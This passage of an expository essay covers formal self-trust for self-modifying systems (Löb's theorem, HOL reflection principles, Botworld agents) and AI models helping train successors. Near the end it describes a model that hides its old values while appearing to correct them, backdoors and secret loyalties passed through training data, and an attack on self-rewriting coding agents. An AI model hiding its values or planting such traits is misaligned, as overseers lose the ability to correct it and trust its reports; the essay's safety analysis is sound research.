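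3. They work up from symbols to longer expressions. If `Suc` and `x` each have the right meaning, then so does `Suc x`. For each expression, their program produces a theorem stating this, which HOL4 checks.
4. A whole sentence has a truth value as its meaning. The inner sentence is therefore true in the model exactly when the outer sentence is true.

Here □φ means "inner HOL proves φ". If □φ, the earlier soundness theorem implies that φ is true in every model, including this one, and so φ holds.

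For this to work, μ must be large enough to hold the copies. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that the size of μ is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*. A cardinal is the size of a set. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is larger than the size of the set of whole numbers, and you cannot reach it by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by joining fewer than that many smaller sets, just as you cannot reach an infinite set by collecting all the subsets of a finite set or by joining finitely many finite sets. Standard set theory, if consistent, cannot prove that such a cardinal exists. The assumption is stronger than Harrison's axiom and stronger than a model of HOL requires. Fallenstein and Kumar chose it because set theorists know it well, so readers need not judge a list of requirements written specially for this construction.

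The result, slightly simplified, is a reflection principle for any given φ:

*If μ is strongly inaccessible and larger than* `ind`*, then □φ → φ.*

The only restriction is that φ must not mention μ. No universe contains a set of all its own members, so μ cannot contain a copy of itself.

As a small test case, let Safe(t, v) mean that v is not equal to t + 1. "For every t, Safe(t, 0)" is then true, because zero does not come directly after any number, while "For every t, Safe(t, 1)" is false, because 1 comes directly after 0. The method gives a reflection principle for both sentences. The principle for the false sentence implies that inner HOL does not prove it, and a logic with even one unprovable sentence is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, HOL cannot prove its own consistency unaided, so the method needs an added assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar also prove a single theorem that covers every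 v, which matters when v stands for a program that nobody has written yet.

### An operating system that may replace itself

Their main example is an operating system that can install a new version of itself but must never overwrite a certain file. The first version is v₀, and its successors are v₁, v₂ and so on.

Suppose the designers freeze the replacement mechanism. Before v₀ installs an update, it checks a HOL proof that the update leaves the file alone until something replaces it in turn. It also compares the text of the two programs, to make sure that the update's replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, is the same as its own. The designers can then argue:

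1. v₀ leaves the file alone until v₁ takes over. They prove this directly.
2. v₀ accepted v₁ only after checking a proof. If the checker is correct, then inner HOL proves that v₁ leaves the file alone until v₂ takes over.
3. By reflection, v₁ really does so.
4. v₁ has the same mechanism as v₀, so lines 2 and 3 apply to v₂ as well, and to every later version.

One reflection principle is enough for any number of updates, and it requires assuming that one inaccessible cardinal exists. More updates don't require stronger assumptions, because the proof accompanying each update concerns only the program's ordinary behaviour and doesn't have to establish that a later proof is trustworthy.

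But a frozen mechanism can never improve. This operating system could not install a repair to its proof checker, such as the one Lean's kernel needed in July 2026, or switch to a faster checker, as Milawa does.

If the designers drop the comparison of texts and let updates change the mechanism, they must require a stronger proof, one showing that the update *and every version it may later install* will leave the file alone. The programmer who writes v₁ must therefore prove something about v₂ without having seen it, knowing only that v₁ will not install v₂ without a proof. To conclude from this that v₂ is safe, the programmer needs a reflection principle inside the proof about v₁, but that proof is in inner HOL, where nobody has assumed an inaccessible cardinal.

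The assumption could go into the sentence itself, so that v₁ comes with a proof of "if μ is strongly inaccessible, then v₁ and its successors are safe", but the principle does not allow sentences that mention μ. Using a second universe, ν, gets around this restriction, but reflecting on "if ν is strongly inaccessible, then ..." requires assuming in outer HOL both that ν is inaccessible and that μ is a larger inaccessible. In general, n such assumptions inside require n + 1 outside. As in the countdown from T₅ to T₀, designers who start with five inaccessibles can cover only a fixed number of updates.

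### The tower of assumptions

Fallenstein and Kumar first give the countdown a general form. They define a statement LCA, for "large-cardinal assumption", about a number and a set P:

- LCA(0, P) means that `ind` fits inside P.
- LCA(n + 1, P) means that P is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset Q for which LCA(n, Q) holds.

LCA(1, μ) is the assumption behind the simple reflection principle. LCA(3, μ) means that μ is inaccessible and contains a smaller inaccessible, which contains a still smaller one with room for `ind`. From here on, LCA(n) is short for LCA(n, μ).

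Safety also takes a number, so Safe(t, v) now means that v and any versions it permits behave safely for t updates. Safe(0, v) covers only v, until something replaces it. Safe(2, v) also covers any version v installs and any version that one installs in turn.

The operating system accepts an update v only with a HOL proof of this requirement:

∀t. (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v))

And this is the principle that Fallenstein and Kumar prove, for every v at once:

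□(∀t. LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)) → ∀t. (LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t, v))

The sentence after the arrow is nearly the same as the sentence in the box, but its assumption has t + 1 in place of t. This makes it a little weaker than what inner HOL proved, because it needs one more inaccessible cardinal. Löb's theorem would apply only if the two sentences were identical.

The extra inaccessible does no harm here, because each update also leaves one fewer update to worry about. Suppose the designers have proved Safe(0, v₀), which means that the first version behaves until something replaces it. For v₀ to be safe for t + 1 updates, everything it can install must be safe for t updates. Anything it can install comes with the required proof, so the principle gives Safe(t, v) for each such v, provided LCA(t + 1) holds. Therefore:

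LCA(t + 1) → Safe(t + 1, v₀)

The same number now appears on both sides. Together with the case t = 0, this gives ∀t. (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v₀)), which is the requirement v₀ places on its successors. If v₁ keeps the mechanism, its author can reuse the argument inside inner HOL, and so can v₂'s author. An author who changes the mechanism needs a new argument but can use the same principle in it.

### Three updates with numbers

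Suppose the designers want to be sure of v₀ and the next three versions, which means proving Safe(3, v₀).

| Version | Updates left to cover | Assumption available | What the next version must satisfy | Assumption that reflection requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | 3 | LCA(3) | Safe(2, v₁) | LCA(2 + 1) = LCA(3) |
| v₁ | 2 | LCA(2) | Safe(1, v₂) | LCA(1 + 1) = LCA(2) |
| v₂ | 1 | LCA(1) | Safe(0, v₃) | LCA(0 + 1) = LCA(1) |
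| v₃ | 0 | LCA(0) | Nothing | None |

In the top row, the designers assume LCA(3) and need Safe(2, v₁). They know that v₁ came with a proof of ∀t. (LCA(t) → Safe(t, v₁)). Reflecting on the case t = 2 gives them Safe(2, v₁) and raises the required assumption from LCA(2) to LCA(3), which they already have.

The second row shows how v₁'s author could have proved that case. Working in inner HOL with only LCA(2), the author needs Safe(1, v₂) for every v₂ that v₁ might accept. Reflection on the case t = 1 requires LCA(2), so LCA(2) is again just enough. v₂'s author has LCA(1) and needs all of it. By v₃, no updates are left to cover, so its author proves directly that v₃ leaves the file alone.

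The table counts down to zero, as the earlier chain did through T₅, T₄ and T₃. In that chain, each agent had a different logic, and the designers had to choose the starting number when they built the first agent. Here, though, all four versions use the same HOL and can have the same mechanism with the same requirement. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 are values of t in proofs that cover every t, so the same proofs cover a thousand updates by setting t = 1,000, without changing any program. Covering every finite number is enough, because if some version ever overwrites the file, it does so after a finite number of updates.

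The proof of the principle uses a slightly different model of inner HOL for each t, which is roughly where the name *model polymorphism* comes from. Fallenstein and Soares had set out the technique on paper for MIRI in January 2015. Kumar and Fallenstein's 2017 slides, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, express it with a number κ whose value never has to be specified. If the logic proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than zero, then the statement holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. Each act of reflection therefore reduces κ by one.

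### Paying for every level

The designers' conclusion remains conditional unless they assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar show that this assumption could come from standard set theory with a *Mahlo cardinal* added, where one can construct a model of HOL in which every level of the tower holds. A Mahlo cardinal κ is strongly inaccessible and has κ inaccessibles below it, though the full definition requires more. The tower needs far less, since an inaccessible with infinitely many others below it would be enough. Set theorists often assume Mahlo cardinals, and computer scientists have used them to justify some of the more powerful type systems in theorem provers.

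The guarantee that the file is safe depends on the assumption that enormous sets exist, and could fail if that assumption were false. A statement of the form "if LCA(t), then ..." is automatically true when LCA(t) is false. If HOL could disprove LCA(1), the proof for v₁ would need to cover only the case t = 0, which is that v₁ itself leaves the file alone. The replacement mechanism in v₁ could then accept anything, including a v₂ that overwrites the file. If HOL could disprove only LCA(1,000) and the levels above it, the guarantee would cover the first thousand updates and no later ones.

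An error in the set-theoretic assumptions would not make the first update unsafe, but it could let a careless or malicious author weaken the rules for later updates. Nobody has found a contradiction in these assumptions after many decades of work. A fault in the proof checker or a wrong definition of Safe seems much more likely to cause a failure. Still, the assumptions belong to the trusted base, and testing the operating system would not reveal whether they are true.

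In return, the designers can accept a wider range of successors than Milawa, which rejects even a sound checker if it is stronger than the original. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest an extensible version of HOL that would instead require a proof that the new checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only true statements, and a stronger checker could in principle pass this test. They left that system and a practical comparison with Milawa's approach for later work.

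### Difficulties that the theory had not shown

They did write the software for the reflection principles in HOL4, in about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof. A user supplies a statement and the definitions it depends on, and the software produces the matching reflection principle as a theorem. According to MIRI's post announcing the work, *New paper*, they went beyond the mathematics because few people had tried to model a theorem prover inside a theorem prover, and Fallenstein thought that theory alone might give a poor idea of where the engineering would be hard.

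The worst difficulty came from *polymorphism*, which means defining something once and using it at many types. A HOL user defines lists once, then uses them for numbers, truth values, or other lists. In the special model, each use needs its own interpretation, which must be the copy of the right outer object. There are infinitely many possible uses, so the software handles only those that occur in the user's statement. Lists of numbers and lists of truth values could also happen to get the same copy in μ, and then different uses of a definition could not always be distinguished in the model. Fallenstein and Kumar prevented this by attaching the name of the type to each copy.

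HOL's choice operator also caused trouble. Given a property, it returns some object with that property, if one exists, but the axioms do not specify which. Inner and outer HOL might therefore choose different objects, so a statement that uses the operator could be true in one and false in the other. Fallenstein and Kumar had to prove that a model can agree with outer HOL on any finite number of choices. Users also have to assemble an explicit list of the definitions behind a statement before the software can rebuild them in inner HOL, because HOL4 does not normally keep one.

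### What became of the toy agents

Fallenstein and Kumar next wanted to build small agents that use the principle to replace themselves. The Future of Life Institute's grant page, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, lists a recommended award of $36,750. According to the page, the known ways around the self-reference problem existed only as pen-and-paper proofs, and formal reasoning software did not support them well enough to make them easy to study.

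The agents were to run in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. An agent's program is part of the environment in Botworld, whereas textbooks usually place the agent outside the environment, sending in actions and receiving observations. At each step the program outputs both an action and the program that will run next, so the agent can replace itself at any step.

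The design divides an agent into a *suggester* and a *verifier*. The suggester can be as complicated as its author likes, and nobody has to trust it. The verifier is short. At each step:

1. The verifier runs a default program, which gives an action and a next program.
2. It runs the suggester, which may offer a different action and next program, with a theorem.
3. It checks that the theorem has the required form, which is that the suggestion leads to a result at least as good as the default.
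4. If so, it uses the suggestion. Otherwise it uses the default.

The goal was an agent that turns itself into a provably safe agent of the same design, where "safe" could mean, for example, that a certain robot survives. The reflection problem returns because a successor program with its own suggester and verifier will act on theorems that nobody has yet seen.

When Kumar and Fallenstein reported on the project at a conference in Asilomar in 2017, they had described Botworld in HOL, designed the suggester and verifier, and proved part of the design correct. The library for model polymorphism was unfinished, and so was Candle, which the verifier needed to check theorems.

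One obstacle was that the verifier has to run whatever program the suggester is. CakeML had no verified way to do that, so the suggester's code was pasted into the verifier beforehand. CakeML's developers added the operation, Eval, in 2023, a year after Candle appeared.

The other obstacle was the number of definitions. To prove that one move in Botworld is at least as good as another, a suggester needs definitions of Botworld, of the value of each outcome, and of the machinery for model polymorphism, all inside the copy of HOL that Candle uses. The reflection software took longer to process each definition as their number grew. Kumar and Fallenstein began a second version that treats as many definitions as possible as axioms.

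Kumar and Fallenstein concluded that a self-improving Botworld agent "looks possible, but with more effort than anticipated". They estimated four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on CakeML and the other prerequisites. They also thought it premature to attempt proofs about real AI systems, because nobody could yet state precisely what such a system should do. In Botworld, the requirement that a robot survive can be stated precisely, but even there the agent was incomplete. Amin's gates can themselves change if a gate one level up approves. Nine years after Kumar and Fallenstein's work, Amin still listed the proof theory of iterated reflection among the open questions.

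## The dispute over whether a fixed outside logic is enough

Fallenstein and Kumar wanted agents that could replace even their own proof checkers, and the work took a lot of effort. Some researchers had doubted from the start that agents needed this ability. They argued that engineers already prove properties of programs that change, so engineers could keep one trusted checker outside the program and require a proof with every change, as CakeML's developers do with HOL4. Others replied that this works only while somebody can understand the next version's design in detail.

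### A program with a replaceable routine

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford who had worked on both AI and program verification, thought MIRI worried about Löb's theorem because it had not looked at concrete cases. In an online discussion in 2013 he sketched one. A program X runs in a loop. On each pass it calls a routine named `chooseAction` to pick an action, updates its record of the state of the world, and calculates a score called utility. X may replace `chooseAction` with a new routine, which turns it into a program X₂, if it can verify a condition such as this:

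∃N. ∀n > N. utility₂(n) > utility(n)

In words, from some point on, X₂ always scores higher than X would have.

Probably no procedure can settle this for every possible routine. Steinhardt answered that X doesn't need such a procedure, because it chooses the replacement and can choose one that is easy to reason about. X could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of regions and draw an arrow from one region to another whenever the new routine might lead from some state in the first to some state in the second. The resulting map includes every transition that can happen, though it may also include some that can't. A computer can follow the arrows to check whether any path leads to a bad region. If none does, no real run does either.

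For harder cases, X could require each change to come with a proof that it is safe. X would then reject some safe changes that have no proof, but Steinhardt thought this a small loss. A participant who worked on program analysis objected that undecidable problems come up constantly in the field, and that researchers cope by designing languages in which these problems cannot arise. That approach is close to what Steinhardt had proposed.

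### The millionth successor

Benja Fallenstein replied that undecidability was not her concern. She said that requiring a proof with each change was the obvious strategy and the starting point of MIRI's work. She asked Steinhardt to look at why he believed his own program, X, would be safe. He reasoned that X accepts only changes that come with a proof of safety, so its successor will be safe. This argument goes from "there is a proof that the change is safe" to "the change is safe". Steinhardt could take this step because he was reasoning about X from outside, but by Löb's theorem, X cannot take it in general for proofs in its own logic.

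She argued that X would need to take it in a long chain of successors. Suppose AI number 1 builds number 2, and so on up to number 1,000,000. Number 999,999, which designs the last one, is far smarter than the first and uses principles that nobody understood at the start. Neither number 1 nor whoever approves it can follow that design. Both have to rely on the argument that number 1,000,000 is safe because its builder builds only safe AIs, which is true because of how that builder came about, and so on back to the beginning.

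Fallenstein distinguished inspecting a successor from trusting its reasoning. Someone who inspects a program might notice that a variable goes down by one on each pass through a loop and that the loop stops at zero, and conclude that the program doesn't run forever. Someone who trusts its reasoning concludes that the program will have a good reason for whatever it does. Löb's theorem limits this kind of trust, whereas verification tools rely on inspection. *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, uses chess to show why inspection has limits. A programmer whose chess program plays better than any human cannot predict its moves, even while growing more confident that it will win.

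Steinhardt still found the argument too abstract, since he had seen no concrete example of the problem and everything he knew from AI and verification counted against it. Fallenstein said she could describe toy agents that ran into the problem, but not a real self-rewriting AI, because nobody could yet write one down. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the problem with MIRI, took a position in between. People evidently reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs match reality, and no formal framework captured how they do this. He thought that was worth understanding, even though nobody expected an AI's failure to overcome Löb's theorem to end the world.

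Fallenstein was right that Steinhardt's safety argument uses a reflection principle. But a fixed checker can still work for a chain of a million successors. Suppose every version must submit its proofs to the same unchanged checker. Version 999,999 writes the proof about version 1,000,000, and the checker verifies it line by line, which doesn't require understanding the design. The people at the start don't have to understand the design either. They need one reflection principle for that checker, as in Fallenstein and Kumar's example of an operating system with a frozen replacement mechanism.

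The plan fails if the checker itself has to change, or if a version can create successors without going through the checker. Fallenstein also had the second possibility in mind, since she described a program that goes out into the world and uses whatever computing hardware it finds. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines agents that see their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. If an operating system has a single installation command, its designers can put the checker there, but an agent that can build computers could produce a successor through almost any of its actions. A proof that the agent is safe must then cover what those computers will do, which requires the reasoning about another reasoner that the fixed checker was supposed to avoid.

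### The puppy and the safety module

Another participant offered a test case. A robot arm sits in a box with cooking tools, the ingredients for a cake, and a red button that kills a puppy. A planner proposes actions, and a safety module vetoes any action with more than a negligible chance of pressing the button. The module also vetoes actions whose results it cannot predict, such as throwing tools around. The test case assumes that the module has no bugs.

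The cakes are not very good, so the builders let the planner edit a copy of its own code and switch to it, subject to the same veto. The planner proposes to replace a slow sorting routine in the code, bubble sort, with a faster one, merge sort. Someone had answered that the AI would be safe but unable to improve itself effectively, because nobody had designed the module with self-modification in mind. The commenter asked whether the module would really refuse the change.

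The answer depends on which part of the program changes:

- **The sorting routine.** Both routines turn any list into the same sorted list. A module that can check proofs could approve this change by comparing the two, without considering what either of them "believes".
- **The planner.** If the module stays in place and still vetoes actions, it can let in any planner at all, however clever, because it never relied on the planner's judgment.
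- **The safety module.** Suppose the builders want a module that knows more physics and would let the arm toss a spoon into the sink. The old module cannot examine every future toss. It would have to accept that whatever the new module judges safe is safe, and since it refuses whatever it cannot predict, it would refuse this.

The commenter's doubts are therefore justified for most improvements to the baking. MIRI's problem arises only when someone wants a module with better judgment, rather than a faster one that reaches the same verdicts.

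### How small each risk must be

In the MIRI interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein conceded that no realistic AI will find a proof that its actions lead to good outcomes, and she called the proof-seeking agent a toy model. She still expected proofs to play a part, because an AI might rewrite itself billions of times and each rewrite could go wrong. If each of a billion rewrites carries a risk below 1 in 100 billion, the AI has at least a 99% chance of surviving them all. Experiments cannot establish a risk that low, because nobody can simulate beforehand how the AI will behave once it is far more powerful. The only method she knew for that was formally checked proof.

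Steinhardt had suggested instead using a *martingale*, a kind of random process that statisticians can use to limit the total risk over a very long time, even when every step is uncertain. As he described it, this works by making the failures coincide. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI makes a thousand changes, each with a 1% chance of going wrong. If the failures are independent, the chance that every change goes well is about 1 in 23,000. If they all have the same cause, so that either everything fails or nothing does, the chance is 99%. Compiler testers wanted independence because a single uncompromised check is enough to expose a backdoor. Here every step has to succeed, so it is better for the failures to coincide.

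Fallenstein accepted that this would allow somewhat larger risks at some steps, but said that most steps would still need extremely high confidence.

A fixed proof checker does much of what Steinhardt wanted. If its kernel is sound, every proof it accepts is valid, so a million changes checked by that kernel do not carry a million separate risks of a false proof. However, the risk grows with use, because a proposer that keeps submitting proofs is, in effect, also searching for bugs in the kernel. People working with AI found such bugs in Lean in July 2026.

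Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Fallenstein for MIRI, objected that formal verification scales badly and takes a lot of human labour. Fallenstein expected future AIs to do that labour themselves, and thought someone could design an AI whose intuitions about code were easy to turn into proofs. She accepted that an AI might rely on experience for tasks like image processing, where it can recover from a mistake, but probably not for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals.

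### What the existing systems let change

The verified systems, and the designs based on them, differ in how much they keep fixed and what they pay for the rest.

| System | What can change | What stays fixed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| CakeML | The compiler | HOL4 | People must write a new proof for each version |
| Milawa | The proof checker | The logic, and the code that installs new checkers | No new checker can prove anything the original could not |
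| Operating system with a frozen mechanism (a design) | Everything except the replacement mechanism | The proof checker | Nobody can repair or improve the checker |
| Operating system with the tower of assumptions (a design) | The replacement mechanism too | HOL, and the requirement that each update must meet | One more large-cardinal assumption for each further update covered |
| Amin's interpreter | The interpreter's rules, and the standards for changing them | Lean's kernel | Every change needs a proof |

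CakeML supports Steinhardt's view, because a theorem about all programs also applies to the compiler's own source, without any reflection principle. But this support is limited, because the compiler makes no judgments and nobody has to trust its reasoning.

Milawa is the only finished system in this report that replaces its whole proof checker. But it only compares what two checkers accept. The general argument that switching from one checker to the next is safe is made in HOL4, so Davis and Myreen needed a fixed outside logic even for Milawa.

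The tower of assumptions gives up less, since it would let a successor use better methods of proof than its predecessor. But it has a practical drawback as well as a mathematical one. In the online discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a variant of the same idea, one contributor points out that the agents believe their chain of successors will end. At some point an agent would run out of assumptions and fail to build the next one.

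Keeping the logic fixed rules out some changes that its designers would consider safe. If HOL is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so a system that accepts only HOL proofs must reject any successor whose safety depends on HOL being consistent. The designers almost certainly believe it is, since they chose it. They also cannot switch to a better logic if someone invents one. These limits have mattered little for compilers, whose correctness does not depend on the consistency of HOL. A fixed checker is a more practical problem, because checkers have bugs that their users want to fix.

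### A fixed level above a learning system

Years later, in an online discussion of Abram Demski's research plans, a commenter proposed deliberately accepting such limits. The commenter agreed that the Löbian obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but thought it made the research much harder. The commenter suggested that it might be easier to assume a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, general enough for the AI it produces to become very powerful, and then argue that this AI will have desirable properties. This applies Steinhardt's idea to learning instead of proof.

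Demski doubted that the upper level would stay in control. If nobody understands what a learning algorithm produces, nobody can rule out inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. Those agents might change themselves even though the algorithm that produced them stayed the same. Demski added that arguments about what the algorithm will eventually settle on do not help much, because interesting learning systems take too long to settle. The commenter answered that a good guarantee for the whole system would imply that any inner agents were too well contained to change themselves.

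That is true, but it makes containment the main thing to prove. HOL4 stays fixed while CakeML changes because people run HOL4 separately and the compiler has no access to it. In a learning system, somebody would have to show that whatever the algorithm produces also cannot get around the fixed level. The same difficulty arises with an agent that can build successors without using the official installation command.

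### Changes that carry their own proofs

Amin defends a version of Steinhardt's plan with newer tools. In the 1980s, researchers built programming languages, beginning with 3-LISP, in which a running program could inspect and rewrite the interpreter running it. These languages were elegant but very hard to reason about. Mitchell Wand showed in 1998 that in one such setting, two pieces of code are interchangeable only if they are identical apart from the names of their variables. A programmer can normally replace x + x with 2 × x because the result is the same, but this is no longer safe if other code can inspect how the expression is written and behave differently depending on what it finds.

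Researchers mostly retreated to more restricted tools. Amin argues that self-modification is not unreasonable in itself, and that until recently people had no practical way to check it. In the interpreter demonstration, Lean's kernel checks the proofs, and the gate accepts only *conservative extensions*, which may add new behaviour but must not change existing results. For example, after an extension lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, (+ 1 2) still gives 3.

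Amin separates the policy, which applies to one change at a time, from the guarantee, which covers everything the gate has admitted so far. Conservative extension works well here because it carries over from one change to the next. If the second version keeps all the results of the first, and the third keeps all those of the second, then the third also keeps all those of the first. After any number of changes, people can know that the interpreter still does everything it did originally without having to understand the latest version.

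The same policy also excludes repairs. If the original interpreter had a bug that made (+ 1 2) give 4, a correction would change an existing result, so the gate would have to reject it. The system can change a gate's policy through the gate one level up, which has its own policy. But Lean's kernel checks the proof at every level, so Amin has made the standard for accepting changes flexible while keeping the proof checker fixed. This leaves open Fallenstein's question about replacing the checker, and bugs in the kernel remain a risk.

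Amin does not claim to have solved this. The open questions include the proof theory of iterated reflection and which systems and gates are inherently incompatible.

### Trust without proof

Demski's alternative was to stop asking for proofs about each action. In the discussion about the fixed meta-level, Demski reported having lost interest in the Löbian approach because results about probability could be strong enough and required solutions that looked less suspicious. In comments published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, MIRI said that the systems its work was meant for need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do.

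Demski and colleagues define trust as not preferring to modify another agent when given the chance. An agent trusts its future self if it sees nothing to gain from rewriting itself. Their agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the choice you would have wanted to commit to before you learned your situation.

Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, meaning its response to every situation it might face. They assume that the world is "fair", in the sense that the agent's results depend only on how it behaves and not on how it is built. The argument is then short:

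1. Take any policy that includes rewriting oneself. Some other policy produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting.
2. Because the world is fair, both policies have the same expected value.
3. The agent therefore never strictly prefers the policy that includes rewriting.

They do not find this satisfying, because an agent that has worked out every future response in advance isn't trusting anybody. MIRI had made a similar complaint in 2015 when it announced *Vingean Reflection*, which argued that standard expected utility theory fails to capture reasoning in general terms about a smarter successor.

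They therefore turn to an agent that makes one choice at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will probably press red the other time, it does better to press red now, so it may settle for $5. It would then have a reason to turn itself into an agent that plans both choices together.

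The most interesting theorem assumes that such problems do not arise. The agent knows that it will use the same rule to make later choices but not what those choices will be, and it still sees no advantage in rewriting itself. It trusts its reasoning rather than relying on inspection, and it needs no proof that any particular action is safe.

But the theorem's assumptions are strong. The agent must expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option, before it knows which option that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The agent must also make accurate estimates about its own estimates, which is difficult for reasons related to Löb's theorem. Each rewrite may change only one response and may not cause further rewrites. This excludes Fallenstein's chain, in which each version builds the next,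 so the theorem is not yet an answer to her.

Their kind of trust is also compatible with bad goals, because an agent that wants something harmful may see no reason to change either. Demski and colleagues think the case where a human has to trust an AI is perhaps even more important than the case where an AI trusts its successor. A result about an AI trusting its successor helps preserve a safety property, but people still need to decide which properties are worth preserving.

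### Who vouches for the outside logic

Davis and Myreen describe the soundness of the logic as perhaps the easiest part of trusting a theorem prover. Some provers use logics that experts have studied for a long time, and the soundness proofs are often short enough to check by hand. But those proofs must themselves be carried out in some logic. Milawa's logic was proved sound in HOL4, and HOL's in set theory. Mathematicians could support set theory with a still stronger theory, but they ultimately rely on human judgment, accepting set theory mainly because its axioms seem right and nobody has found a contradiction in a century of use.

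A fixed outside logic solves the problem for CakeML and Milawa. The decision to accept HOL is made by people, not by the compiler or the prover, and they do not have to make it again for later versions.

In the interview with MIRI, Fallenstein asked why an AI should not trust its own proofs, given that its designers trust them. The designers can add an axiom that the AI's logic can be trusted but, as with T₀ and T₁, this produces a stronger logic that the axiom does not cover. An agent that must trust its successors' reasoning then faces the same problem with the stronger logic.

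Unlimited self-trust can also go wrong in a less obvious way, which Fallenstein and Soares call the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent must press a button at some point, but may wait whenever it can prove that a later version will press it. If it trusts its later versions' proofs completely, it can reason that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have proved that a later one will. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

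People can build their trust in one particular logic into a machine, but not their ability to decide whether to accept a stronger one. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed, without a proof in HOL, that inaccessible cardinals exist. They relied on what set theorists had come to accept. A machine with a fixed logic would have to stop and ask a person to make such a decision.

Whether this is a defect depends on how often the machine would have to stop for a new logic. If it needed one for each of a million successors, people could not keep up and would soon be approving logics they did not understand. Milawa replaced its checker ten times without changing its logic, and CakeML's developers have used HOL for more than a decade. So far, people have needed extra assumptions mainly to prove things about a logic itself, as Harrison did for HOL.

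## AI models that help build their successors: where the compiler comparison holds and fails

The compilers, provers and toy agents described so far are programs that people wrote. An AI model such as Claude is mostly a file of *weights*, billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. A training program starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the model is good at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. AI models now do much of the work of building newer ones, and several writers have asked whether a model could pass on a hidden trait as Thompson's compiler did.

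### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Claude also runs experiments. Two human researchers spent about a week on an open AI safety problem and closed 23% of the gap between the lowest and highest results they could expect, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic reports that people are still much better at choosing goals, and that no model can yet design and build its successor alone.

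METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

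Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reads METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. A few days before Cotra's article, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

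### Who has compared models with Thompson's compiler

One online essay treats a model's training data and design as its source code, and the trained weights as its executable. The essay imagines a model that helps to train its next version. An evaluator asks the model what it values, dislikes the answer, and tells it to correct the fault. The model could do that, or it could make later versions give a better answer but keep the old values. The essay concludes that people could never fully trust the correction, even if they checked every input to the training.

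That goes too far. A compiler builds its successor directly, which we wrote as e₂ = e₁(s₂). For a model, let w₁ and w₂ be the old and new weights, c₂ the training code, d₂ the training data, and T the computer system that carries out the training. Then:

w₂ = T(c₂, d₂)

The old model is not in this formula because it acts earlier, when it writes part of the code or the data. Unless it can tamper with T, it can pass on traits only through files that people can store and examine. In Thompson's attack, the corresponding files were clean. The xz backdoor is a closer parallel because its harmful material was in the published files and looked harmless.

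Developers often start from an older model's weights instead of random ones. The formula is then w₂ = T(c₂, d₂, w₁), and a trait can carry over directly from w₁, much as a backdoor does from e₁.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model's weights are in effect code that nobody wrote, so anyone able to change them could add a backdoor that users would not see. It concludes that people need *interpretability*, the study of what the numbers inside a model do. It also notes that the analogy is limited, because a corrupt compiler could rig the tools people use to inspect it, while a model will not be able to hide its weights this way for the foreseeable future. Anyone with access to the file can read every number in it exactly, but doesn't know what the numbers mean.

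Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, warns that a model could pass a *secret loyalty* on to its successors. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to serve a particular person or organisation without telling its users. Once AI does nearly all of a company's research, such a model could tamper with the training of later models to give them the same loyalty. The author thinks these attacks could become catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research.

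Forethought wants companies to prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, to audit each trained model, and to keep a tamper-proof record of all its training data. The author suspects that the leading companies currently manage only the audits. If nothing prevented swaps, an attacker would probably not bother tampering with the training data. Cox made the same point about compilers.

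### An experiment with agents that rewrite themselves

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested a version of Thompson's attack on three research systems. In each, an AI coding agent tries a set of programming tasks, checks its score, and rewrites its own instructions or tools to improve. The underlying model stays the same. They played an attacker who supplies the tasks but cannot directly modify the agent or the model.

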